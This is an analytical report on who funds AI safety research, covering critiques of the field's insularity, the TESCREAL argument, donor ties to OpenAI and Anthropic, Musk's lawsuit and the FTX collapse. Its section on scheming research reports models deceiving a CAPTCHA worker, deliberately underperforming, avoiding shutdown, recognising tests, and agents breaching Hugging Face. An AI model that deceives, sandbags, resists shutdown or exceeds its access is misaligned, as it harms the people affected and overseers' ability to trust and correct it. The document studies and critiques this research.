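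Some researchers complain that no funder gives enough money to experiments with human subjects. These experiments matter because several proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on human judgment. In one of them, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. If people reliably choose the more persuasive side even when it is wrong, the method will fail however good the software is. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists for this reason. The dataset doesn't list such experiments as a separate research direction, so it can't be used to measure the shortage. Irving now leads Resolution, whose $160 million from Coefficient Giving could pay for many of these experiments.

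## The charge that donors' beliefs narrowed the field

Some critics think the field had narrowed its questions before grantmakers compared any proposals. They argue that donors and researchers share a worldview in which extinction matters most, that they hire and review one another inside a closed network, and that their focus on extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and one could be true without the others. For example, researchers who share a worldview could still welcome outsiders, and a closed network might not divert money or attention from other work.

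### A shared worldview

In *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, Ahmed (2023) describes how she and her colleagues at Princeton University began tracking AI safety in spring 2022. They first identified the research, fellowships, institutions and community activities that donors were funding, then analysed what the money had produced.

The team described four settings where people in the field form and spread ideas. Through online forums and career services, a student who has read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* can find people to discuss it with, and later a job. Professional forecasters predict when AI will reach certain milestones, and some people treat an early predicted date as a reason to fund more safety research. Researchers write papers on alignment (making AI systems act according to human values) and on the unexpected abilities of larger models. Prize competitions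 offer up to $1 million for answers to technical problems, and organisers increasingly attached them to academic computer science conferences.

Ahmed's argument is most persuasive about newcomers. She accepts that a growing number of people in AI safety have no tie to effective altruism or longtermism. But they still pass through institutions that believers built, where they meet an established view of which dangers matter. Donors don't have to reject rival ideas, because people who hold them may never apply. Ahmed asks whether the field could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other points of view.

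The Princeton study is better as a description of this community than as a test of whether money narrowed it. Researchers who start from what a group of donors funded will mostly find people who agree with those donors. The team did not study a comparison group, such as AI ethics or another young science. They also found that the field's research extended beyond extinction to "systemic safety", a category that covers privacy and algorithmic bias.

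Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had worked on AI policy in the White House, were more concerned about the field's methods. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they argued that the main technical agenda could not answer critical questions about AI, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit its dangers. This approach studies an AI system together with the people and organisations that build and use it. For example, a perfectly obedient model could still do great harm if a government used it to track dissidents. This is a fair criticism of the technical work, but less so of the donors' giving as a whole, because the donors were also early funders of research on AI policy.

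The fear of losing control of machines predates the donors' funding. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more efficient. I. J. Good described self-improving machines in the same decade, before most of the field's patrons were born. The donors' early grants widened AI research by adding a subject that hardly anyone else would fund.

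This is a good defence of the early grants, but it is a weaker defence of the present arrangement, in which a few funders can decide which version of an old concern people are paid to work on. Wiener also worried about what automation would do to workers, so his warnings could have inspired a rather different field.

### The argument from eugenics

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher claim about where these shared ideas came from. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for instance, want people to use technology to live much longer and gain new abilities.

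Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across most mental tasks, has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They also argue that the people trying to build it use the language of safety to evade accountability. DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, published the paper. Silva and Oduro (2026) develop the argument in *Whose Safety?*, saying that the TESCREAL movements inherited early eugenicists' ideas about IQ and combine a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse.

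Gebru and Torres mainly criticise the pursuit of AGI, but their argument extends to AI safety because many of its researchers and donors belong to the same movements. Their strongest point is that people who inherit a habit of ranking others by intelligence may be slow to notice when an AI system treats some groups worse than others. That is a good reason to examine the field's record on discrimination.

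But the history of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation and regression, and Gebru's colleagues in AI ethics use such methods to detect bias. Likewise, whether people could control a highly capable AI system depends on the system, not on what the first people to study the problem believed about IQ.

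Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and questions whether the label is informative. The label covers people with opposing aims, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI companies to stop building more powerful systems, and the leaders of those companies, who are competing to build them.

### A closed network

The most detailed complaint about the field's insularity comes from the magazine Transformer, even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder. For example, Transformer reported that the founder of the evaluator METR and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and that METR had hired former staff of Coefficient Giving and Longview. METR began in the research centre of Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI. By the time of the article, Christiano was head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards and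 was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such ties in good faith.

Choices made in good faith still affect who gets into the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers, whereas it was "so much easier" to take somebody he already knew. The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss their results, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones. Its moderators do not consider a job in alignment enough for membership.

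Other fields are tight-knit too. Academics marry each other so often that they call the difficulty of finding two jobs at one university the "two-body problem". AI safety researchers also worked almost alone for close to a decade, so they could hardly have avoided forming a small circle. Now that other researchers study related problems, a better test of insularity is whether AI safety researchers work with them.

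Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured this for AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. From these they drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. It included 4,564 authors, after leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Two people who have never worked together but share a co-author are two steps apart.

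| Measure | Result | Same network with labels shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs of authors within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest routes between the two groups that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest routes that pass through the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |

Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, compared with about half if the groups had mixed freely. Their other results are less striking. In many networks, a few prolific people connect most of the others, and they would have done so here almost as much if Roytburg and Miller had labelled authors at random. They call the connections fragile because removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminated every route through the top 1%, but the same thing happened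 in the shuffled networks.

Roytburg and Miller's classification also suggests more contact than the 83.1% implies. They found that 51% of the 4,564 authors were "mixed", meaning their papers contained keywords from both lists. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) fit the 83.1% total exactly if every link joined two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. This suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side, and both choices would make the fields look further apart.

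The study has no data on funding, so it cannot show that donors caused the separation. Roytburg and Miller also did not measure any other pair of neighbouring specialities. Computer vision experts might write with speech recognition experts just as rarely, and few people would consider that evidence of a schism.

Closed networks are less worrying if outsiders regularly check the results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. This was a pilot that Navaie coded alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie acknowledges that independent verification is limited in mainstream AI research too.

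### Scheming models and signing apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined how a close community might distort its own evidence. They reviewed studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend, and compared them with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

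The early reports about apes were exciting. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently combining two words to name something new. But researchers were fond of their animals, picked out the most impressive moments and did not calculate how often such combinations would occur by chance.

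Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast for ape language research. He recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and discovered that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. In his most famous "sentence," Nim used sixteen signs to beg repeatedly for an orange. After Terrace published his analysis, funders withdrew from the field.

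Summerfield and colleagues see similar conditions in research on scheming. They observe that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects very powerful AI soon, and that people who fear rogue AI may be prone to find it. They criticise the research for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having an unclear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated terms.

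OpenAI's GPT-4 had a researcher's help in the widely repeated anecdote in which it tried to hire a person online to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. The researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing, because the model couldn't use the web. In another study, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning about models that hide their abilities, but it may show only that models follow instructions.

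Summerfield and colleagues also think that sinister stories can make ordinary confusion look like malice. Researchers have told models to finish a set of problems and also to shut down partway through, then reported that some avoided shutdown. A model might waver in the same way if someone told it to recommend one dessert and then mentioned that another was better. The dessert version would make a useful control because nobody would call that wavering a threat to humanity.

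These are strong criticisms of claims about how often models scheme. They matter less when a tester only wants to know whether a model will ever break a particular rule, since one genuine example is enough, even in a contrived setting. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter methods because they take the danger seriously, and they praise the field's high standards for releasing data and code.

Later evidence has weakened some of their objections. They doubted that a model "knows" it is being tested just because it can tell test transcripts from real ones. Anthropic's 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6 addressed this doubt more directly by finding signs of such a belief in the model's internal activity. OpenAI's agents also did real damage when they breached Hugging Face in July 2026, though a breach alone does not prove scheming.

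The critique came from a leading AI safety institute, which is also evidence against the idea that the field cannot criticise itself. The British government funds the institute, so its researchers could criticise donor-funded work without depending on those donors for their salaries.

### Extinction and present harms

Like Ryan Calo, critics from AI ethics argue that a focus on extinction leaves less money, talent and attention for people whom AI is already harming. On this view, someone who loses a job offer to biased hiring software has to wait for help while researchers try to prevent a disaster that may never come. Some supporters of AI safety have encouraged this interpretation. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

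In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who had founded Cambridge's existential-risk centre with Jaan Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, disagreed with the editorial. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

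Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. Commercial airlines have roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this as a crude upper limit on the risk from a technology that might threaten eight billion people. The typical AI researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome is half a million times that limit.

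Price's principle is a good reason for somebody to study the risk, but a funder can't use it to decide how to divide a budget between extinction risk and biased software. Price wants researchers and regulators to work on both, and he thinks the quarrel between the two sides has been an unnecessary distraction.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether alarming messages divert people's attention from those harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI catastrophe. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

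In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. The second experiment gave that argument some support. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, which had 4,800 participants. They considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

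The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make ordinary people forget present harms, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a government has to divide a limited budget between them, and officials hear about extinction for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the results count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

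Conference papers give some indication of what researchers focus on. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. AI safety grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

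Much of this contrast comes from Silva and Oduro's definitions. They told the models to classify research on discrimination and privacy as ethics, and research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe as safety. Each paper could go into only one category, so a study of racial bias would rarely have counted as safety. The growth figures are more informative, but they do not show that safety displaced ethics. The ten conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so ethics research could also have grown, but more slowly.

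Silva and Oduro have a stronger case about the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. These frameworks set out the dangers that would make a company add safeguards. Most list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among those dangers, but not discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Companies wrote these documents, so any influence donors had on them was indirect.

There is less reason to think that the donors' own money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. If Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna had given less to AI safety, their other main causes, such as global health, would probably have received more. A trade-off between safety and ethics is more likely within companies. Lazar and Nelson noted in 2023 that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with current harms. But technology companies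 were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, so they might have cut those teams anyway.

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the two fields should be one, with AI safety covering all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They say many safety researchers would agree with this definition but often treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. The boundary affects whom researchers collaborate with, what they read and which experts governments consult. A wider definition would not redirect money by itself, though, because a donor who cared mainly about extinction could still fund only that part of the field.

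Some researchers have tried to bring the two groups together. Lazar helped organise Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), a two-day meeting in November 2023 between safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference sessions and shared tests, which a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups of people fairly.

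## Donors who also founded or financed AI companies

Several patrons who funded warnings about advanced AI also funded the companies building it. Peter Thiel backed both MIRI and DeepMind. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI the same year he funded safety research at universities, and Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic. Each could argue that careful people ought to build the technology first, but each stood to gain money or control if the company he backed succeeded.

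### From MIRI to DeepMind to OpenAI

According to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI hosted an annual AI conference with Thiel's money, and Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing. Campos and Schiff credit Yudkowsky with introducing both Hassabis and his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg to Thiel. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which opened in 2010 and was the first company with the stated mission of developing AGI. Tallinn's investment fund invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

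Thiel may not have seen any tension between supporting MIRI and supporting DeepMind. A speaker biography published in or after 2012 by SMU, a university in Dallas, credits him with funding "the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute", as MIRI was then called. By then, however, the institute had long been focused on the dangers of AI. This one line is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Thiel wanting advanced AI to arrive and seeing MIRI and DeepMind as two ways to advance the same technology.

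DeepMind's progress then gave others a reason to start a rival. Hagey (2025) traces OpenAI partly to conversations about DeepMind between Thiel and Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive. Google had bought DeepMind by then, and OpenAI's founders concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. That phrase comes from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in the suit Musk later brought. The founders also agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Fortune (2025) reported that they set up OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs, and meant to publish its technology so that no single company could control it.

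Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, less than 4% of the $1 billion that he and its other backers pledged at the launch. He gave $5 million a quarter until 2017 and paid a total of $12.7 million for OpenAI's offices in payments that continued until September 2020. His lawyer once put his total contribution closer to $45 million, according to Fortune. Since the court counted Musk among the largest donors, OpenAI probably had far less than $1 billion to spend in its early years.

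### The $30 million grant

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, as part of a partnership that would put its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and early analysis of policy problems.

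Open Philanthropy (2017) said that the case for its grant to OpenAI depended more on the partnership than on the money. Although most of OpenAI's work at the time aimed to make AI more capable, staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a leading laboratory would have far more influence over events than an organisation that only studied the risks. They thought a place inside such a laboratory would help them understand the technology and react to surprises, and they hoped that a prominent laboratory would make safety research more respectable.

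Open Philanthropy thought that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted this plan, a judgment based largely on the views of its technical advisers, including Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Both men worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant, so readers could discount its judgment, but they had no disinterested opinion to use instead.

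### What OpenAI would have done without it

Critics of the grant say it helped launch the race to build AGI. Moskovitz replied on a forum for effective altruists that there was effectively zero chance OpenAI had needed the grant to get started. He is plainly right, since OpenAI was already more than a year old. His account of what would have happened without the grant is more debatable. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit arm and sought investors before 2019, though its first backers might have given more instead. If OpenAI would have run short sooner, the grant delayed its commercial turn, and Moskovitz hoped that taking part had slowed the field down.

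This argument holds only if investors would have been just as keen on a laboratory with fewer results to show. Suppose each major experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of impressing them. A laboratory with $100 million then has a 63% chance of at least one success, and another $30 million raises this to 73%. A laboratory with $1 billion is almost certain to succeed anyway, so an extra $30 million makes practically no difference.

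The odds are invented, but they show why it matters how much money OpenAI had. The grant equalled nearly four-fifths of everything Musk gave, and it came in the year he stopped his quarterly payments. OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere, or investors might have funded it on its staff's reputations before it had results. Even so, $30 million was probably a substantial sum to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz seems too confident that it did not speed the laboratory up.

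The effect of the board seat is even harder to establish. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to think about them, but he conceded that such influence is difficult to prove. In March 2019, during the term of the grant, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary. It then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property there, according to the court's account on FindLaw. Karnofsky's seat did not prevent this, though he may not have wanted to. Some of the grant's defenders later pointed to OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for alignment research, but that promise proved short-lived.

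Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, was on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts that he returned a few days later and that Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Although Toner's seat was not part of the 2017 agreement, her removal suggests that a seat on OpenAI's board gave safety advocates less power than Open Philanthropy had hoped.

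### The grant as an endorsement

Some critics thought that OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's approval more than its money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) pointed out that the $30 million grant was only 3% of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI. If the grant was too small to matter to OpenAI, he argued, OpenAI must have been getting something else, most obviously the public support of a leading AI safety funder. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried most that newcomers might take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to send money for safety.

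Readers of Hoffman's essay replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, and that pledged money is not the same as money received. Musk's payments have since strengthened the second objection, which weakens Hoffman's inference because a laboratory short of cash has an ordinary reason to accept $30 million. Hoffman's answer was that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy had helped to expand a laboratory whose work he thought increased the danger.

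The endorsement may have had its largest effect on recruitment. A researcher who feared advanced AI might have felt more comfortable joining OpenAI once the main funder of AI safety had a seat on its board. Early recruits' accounts of whether the grant influenced them would be better evidence than its size.

### Shares in Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried were among the original investors, according to *Dustin Moskowitz*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten. Dario Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy while he worked at a laboratory it funded, and he now ran a company in which Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main patron, owned shares.

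An investment creates a conflict of interest that a grant does not. Moskovitz could not profit from the $30 million he gave to OpenAI when it was a non-profit. An investor in Anthropic gains if the company does well, even if he plans to give the profit away, so he has a reason to think well of its safety work. The conflict becomes more serious as Anthropic moves towards a stock-market listing, because some of the same donors fund the organisations that evaluate its models.

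### Musk's suit against OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in August 2024. He alleged that he had given his $38 million on the condition that OpenAI stay a non-profit and keep its technology open. In his account, Altman and Brockman reassured him while they planned a for-profit company, then enriched themselves from it. He accused Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, of helping them. Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company. He also sought up to $150 billion, to be paid to OpenAI's non-profit rather than to him.

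Musk had no written contract. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why, his lawyer said his relationship with Altman was "built on trust". Musk also made many of his gifts through donor-advised funds, whose sponsors legally own the money once it is donated. OpenAI argued that he had therefore lost any right to sue, but in January 2026 the judge ruled that donors may sue to enforce the purpose of a charitable gift, even one made through an intermediary. She also ruled that a trial should settle whether Musk had attached any conditions.

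The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a decision on the merits of his claims. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Gulf News reported that he had three years to bring the claim of breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. The jurors found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

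The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI established only that he sued too late, though OpenAI's lawyer said it confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* more fairly points out that the court left the questions about donors' intentions unanswered.

### What the trial evidence shows about motives

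The emails, private notes and testimony are better evidence of those intentions than the verdict. In 2017 the founders realised that building AGI would cost more than they could raise in donations. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow". The founders also considered a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have a majority stake and almost complete control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

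Brockman testified that Musk demanded such a stake, partly to help raise $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that Musk wanted to decide for himself when to give up control. According to Brockman's account in Cyprus Mail (2026), Musk stormed out of an August 2017 meeting about how to divide the shares and said he would withhold new funding. Brockman was a defendant with a stake worth almost $30 billion, so he had a strong motive to make Musk look greedy. But the exhibits described by The Verge support part of his account by showing that he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worried about Musk's control in the early years.

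Other documents support Musk's side. He largely drafted OpenAI's mission, and during the 2017 talks he insisted that it remain a "philanthropic endeavor". That September he told the others to either leave and start their own company or continue as a non-profit, because he would not pay for somebody else's start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Musk sent this ultimatum a few weeks after the talks about shares failed, so it may reflect attachment to the charity, anger at losing the contest to run it, or both.

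Brockman's private notes are less flattering to OpenAI. "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" he asked himself that autumn. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and turn it into a company without him. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". In March 2018 Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, read Altman's plans for a commercial venture and wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to gather talent so that it could then build something closed and for profit.

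Altman testified that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Musk had raised the same fear about Google. Both men were probably sincere, though each seems to have recognized the danger more easily in others than in himself.

### Hedging or hype

A donor might fund both AI companies and warnings about AI for two opposite reasons. He may be hedging. If he expects AGI to arrive whatever he does, he can sensibly fund research on its dangers and also back the developers he trusts most. His shares may bring him influence, and profits to spend on more safety research. Alternatively, the warnings may be marketing. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so talk of extinction could attract investors and recruits, and persuade governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

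The order of events suggests that these donors were sincere, at least at the start. Thiel was paying for Yudkowsky's conference before he invested in DeepMind. Musk was warning the public about AI in 2014, before OpenAI existed, and Moskovitz's grantmaker had funded safety research for years before anyone could buy shares in Anthropic. None of them had an AGI company of his own to advertise when he began. But a donor's motives can change once he owns part of one, so the early dates are weak evidence of what he wants now.

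Private documents, which were not written for customers, are a better guide to founders' motives than speeches. OpenAI's founders discussed safety among themselves before they had anything to sell, which is hard to explain as marketing. The closest thing to contrary evidence is Brockman's assurance to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI would try to remain a non-profit because its "biggest tool is the moral high ground". Brockman clearly understood that a noble purpose was useful, but he was trying to reassure a donor about OpenAI's legal form, not discussing extinction.

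Musk's later conduct is harder to classify. In March 2023 he started xAI and signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. His lawyers said he founded xAI to honour his long-standing commitment to open-source AI, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025). A critic could say he wanted his rivals to wait while he caught up. He may also have feared other people controlling AGI but trusted himself with it, which would make his warnings both sincere and self-serving.

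Donors who found or finance AI companies as a sincere hedge against dangerous AI can still make the danger worse, because each new company adds to the competitive pressure on the others. Fear of Google's lead helped produce OpenAI, and Musk's quarrel with OpenAI preceded xAI.

A donor's warnings are most informative when they conflict with his financial interests. A donor who is hedging can be expected to support laws that bind his own company, pay outsiders to scrutinise it, and keep speaking up when bad news would lower the value of his shares. One who uses warnings as marketing can be expected to issue them around fundraising and product launches, and to want strict rules mainly for his competitors. Tallinn does fairly well by this standard. He invested in Anthropic, yet he has called for liability laws and funded the watchdog AI Lab Watch. Musk does worse, since the remedies he sought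 in court would have crippled a direct competitor of xAI and left his own company untouched.

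## What happens when the field depends on a few fortunes

Donors' business interests may bias them, but a field that depends on donations can also lose its funding. This happened to AI safety researchers in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed and one of their newest funders shut down as a result. Private funding has since grown several times over, but much of the money researchers now expect depends on the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models many of them examine.

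### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, opened the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for longtermist projects. Its staff hoped to give away at least $100 million in the first year. They ran an open call, approached some organisations directly, and let dozens of outside specialists make or recommend grants. By the end of June they had committed about $130 million across all causes.

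The fund gave AI safety $18.7 million in named grants, or perhaps $32 million in total. The larger figure is almost two-fifths of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical safety in all of 2021. Redwood Research received more than a third of the $18.7 million. FTX supplied nearly two-fifths of what it and Open Philanthropy together gave Redwood that year.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to cover losses at his trading firm, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before the filing, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. It had no endowment, so its ability to pay depended on the exchange. Anyone who had hired staff in expectation of a grant that was never paid had to find the money elsewhere.

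Organisations that had already received their grants were in trouble too. When an American company fails, its administrators can try to recover gifts it made while insolvent during the previous two years, even from recipients who knew nothing of any fraud. The Future Fund was nine months old, so every grant it had paid fell within that period.

FTX's new managers said the Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from the company, and in 2023 they went to court to get records of the money. Effective Ventures, a group of charities at the centre of effective altruism, agreed to repay $26.8 million, everything FTX had given it in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, where the evaluator METR began, said it would return $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. A non-profit that has already spent a grant can repay it only with other donors' money, so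 those donors probably bore some of the cost of the fraud.

### Who filled the gap

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX grants, and Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund offered them quick decisions. Open Philanthropy's own patrons were Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook. Shares in its parent company, Meta, lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022. The tax returns of the couple's foundation, summarised in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, show how well it withstood the fall.

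| Year to June | Assets at year end | Contributions received | Charitable payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.38 billion | $270 million | $168 million |
| 2022 | $4.00 billion | $170 million | $344 million |
| 2023 | $5.86 billion | $1,911 million | $338 million |
| 2024 | $7.94 billion | $801 million | $377 million |

The foundation's total payments across all its causes fell by less than 2% in the year FTX collapsed. Unlike the Future Fund, it had billions of dollars of its own to draw on, and it received another $1.9 billion that year.

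Some organisations lost funding even though the total held steady. Open Philanthropy's recorded grants to Redwood roughly halved in 2023, and with FTX gone as well, Redwood's combined funding from the two fell by more than two-thirds. Its spending may not have fallen as sharply, because some of the 2022 money may have been meant for later years. Also in 2023, the British government put £100 million into its new AI safety institute, about four times what FTX had given the field, though most of the institute's money paid for its own work.

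The scandal also hurt effective altruism's reputation. Bankman-Fried had been one of its leading advocates as well as a donor, and he had presented his business as a way of earning money to give away. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, now says the movement's name has "a lot of baggage", according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

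There is less evidence that AI researchers held the fraud against AI safety. Support for safety research in AI Impacts' surveys was almost the same about a year after the collapse as it had been three months before. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys may have won over enough researchers to hide a loss of support, but the field's standing within the profession clearly survived.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animal research, says effective altruists learned from the episode not to rely too heavily on one funder (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). AI safety has not managed to do this, since it still gets most of its private money from Coefficient Giving.

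### Anthropic's flotation

FTX's most valuable holdings included shares in Anthropic. The administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which helped them repay customers. They would have raised far more by waiting. On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million new shares at $83 each, above the range it had advertised. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

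The company, its founders and its staff have promised a large part of this wealth to good causes. The table shows the value of each promise at the $83 offer price. The share counts and estimates come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which drew them from the company's filing and news reports.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders, 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; sales barred for up to a year |
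| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, 5% of the company | $70 billion | No timetable for spending |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | About $66 billion | Most staff cannot sell or give the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |

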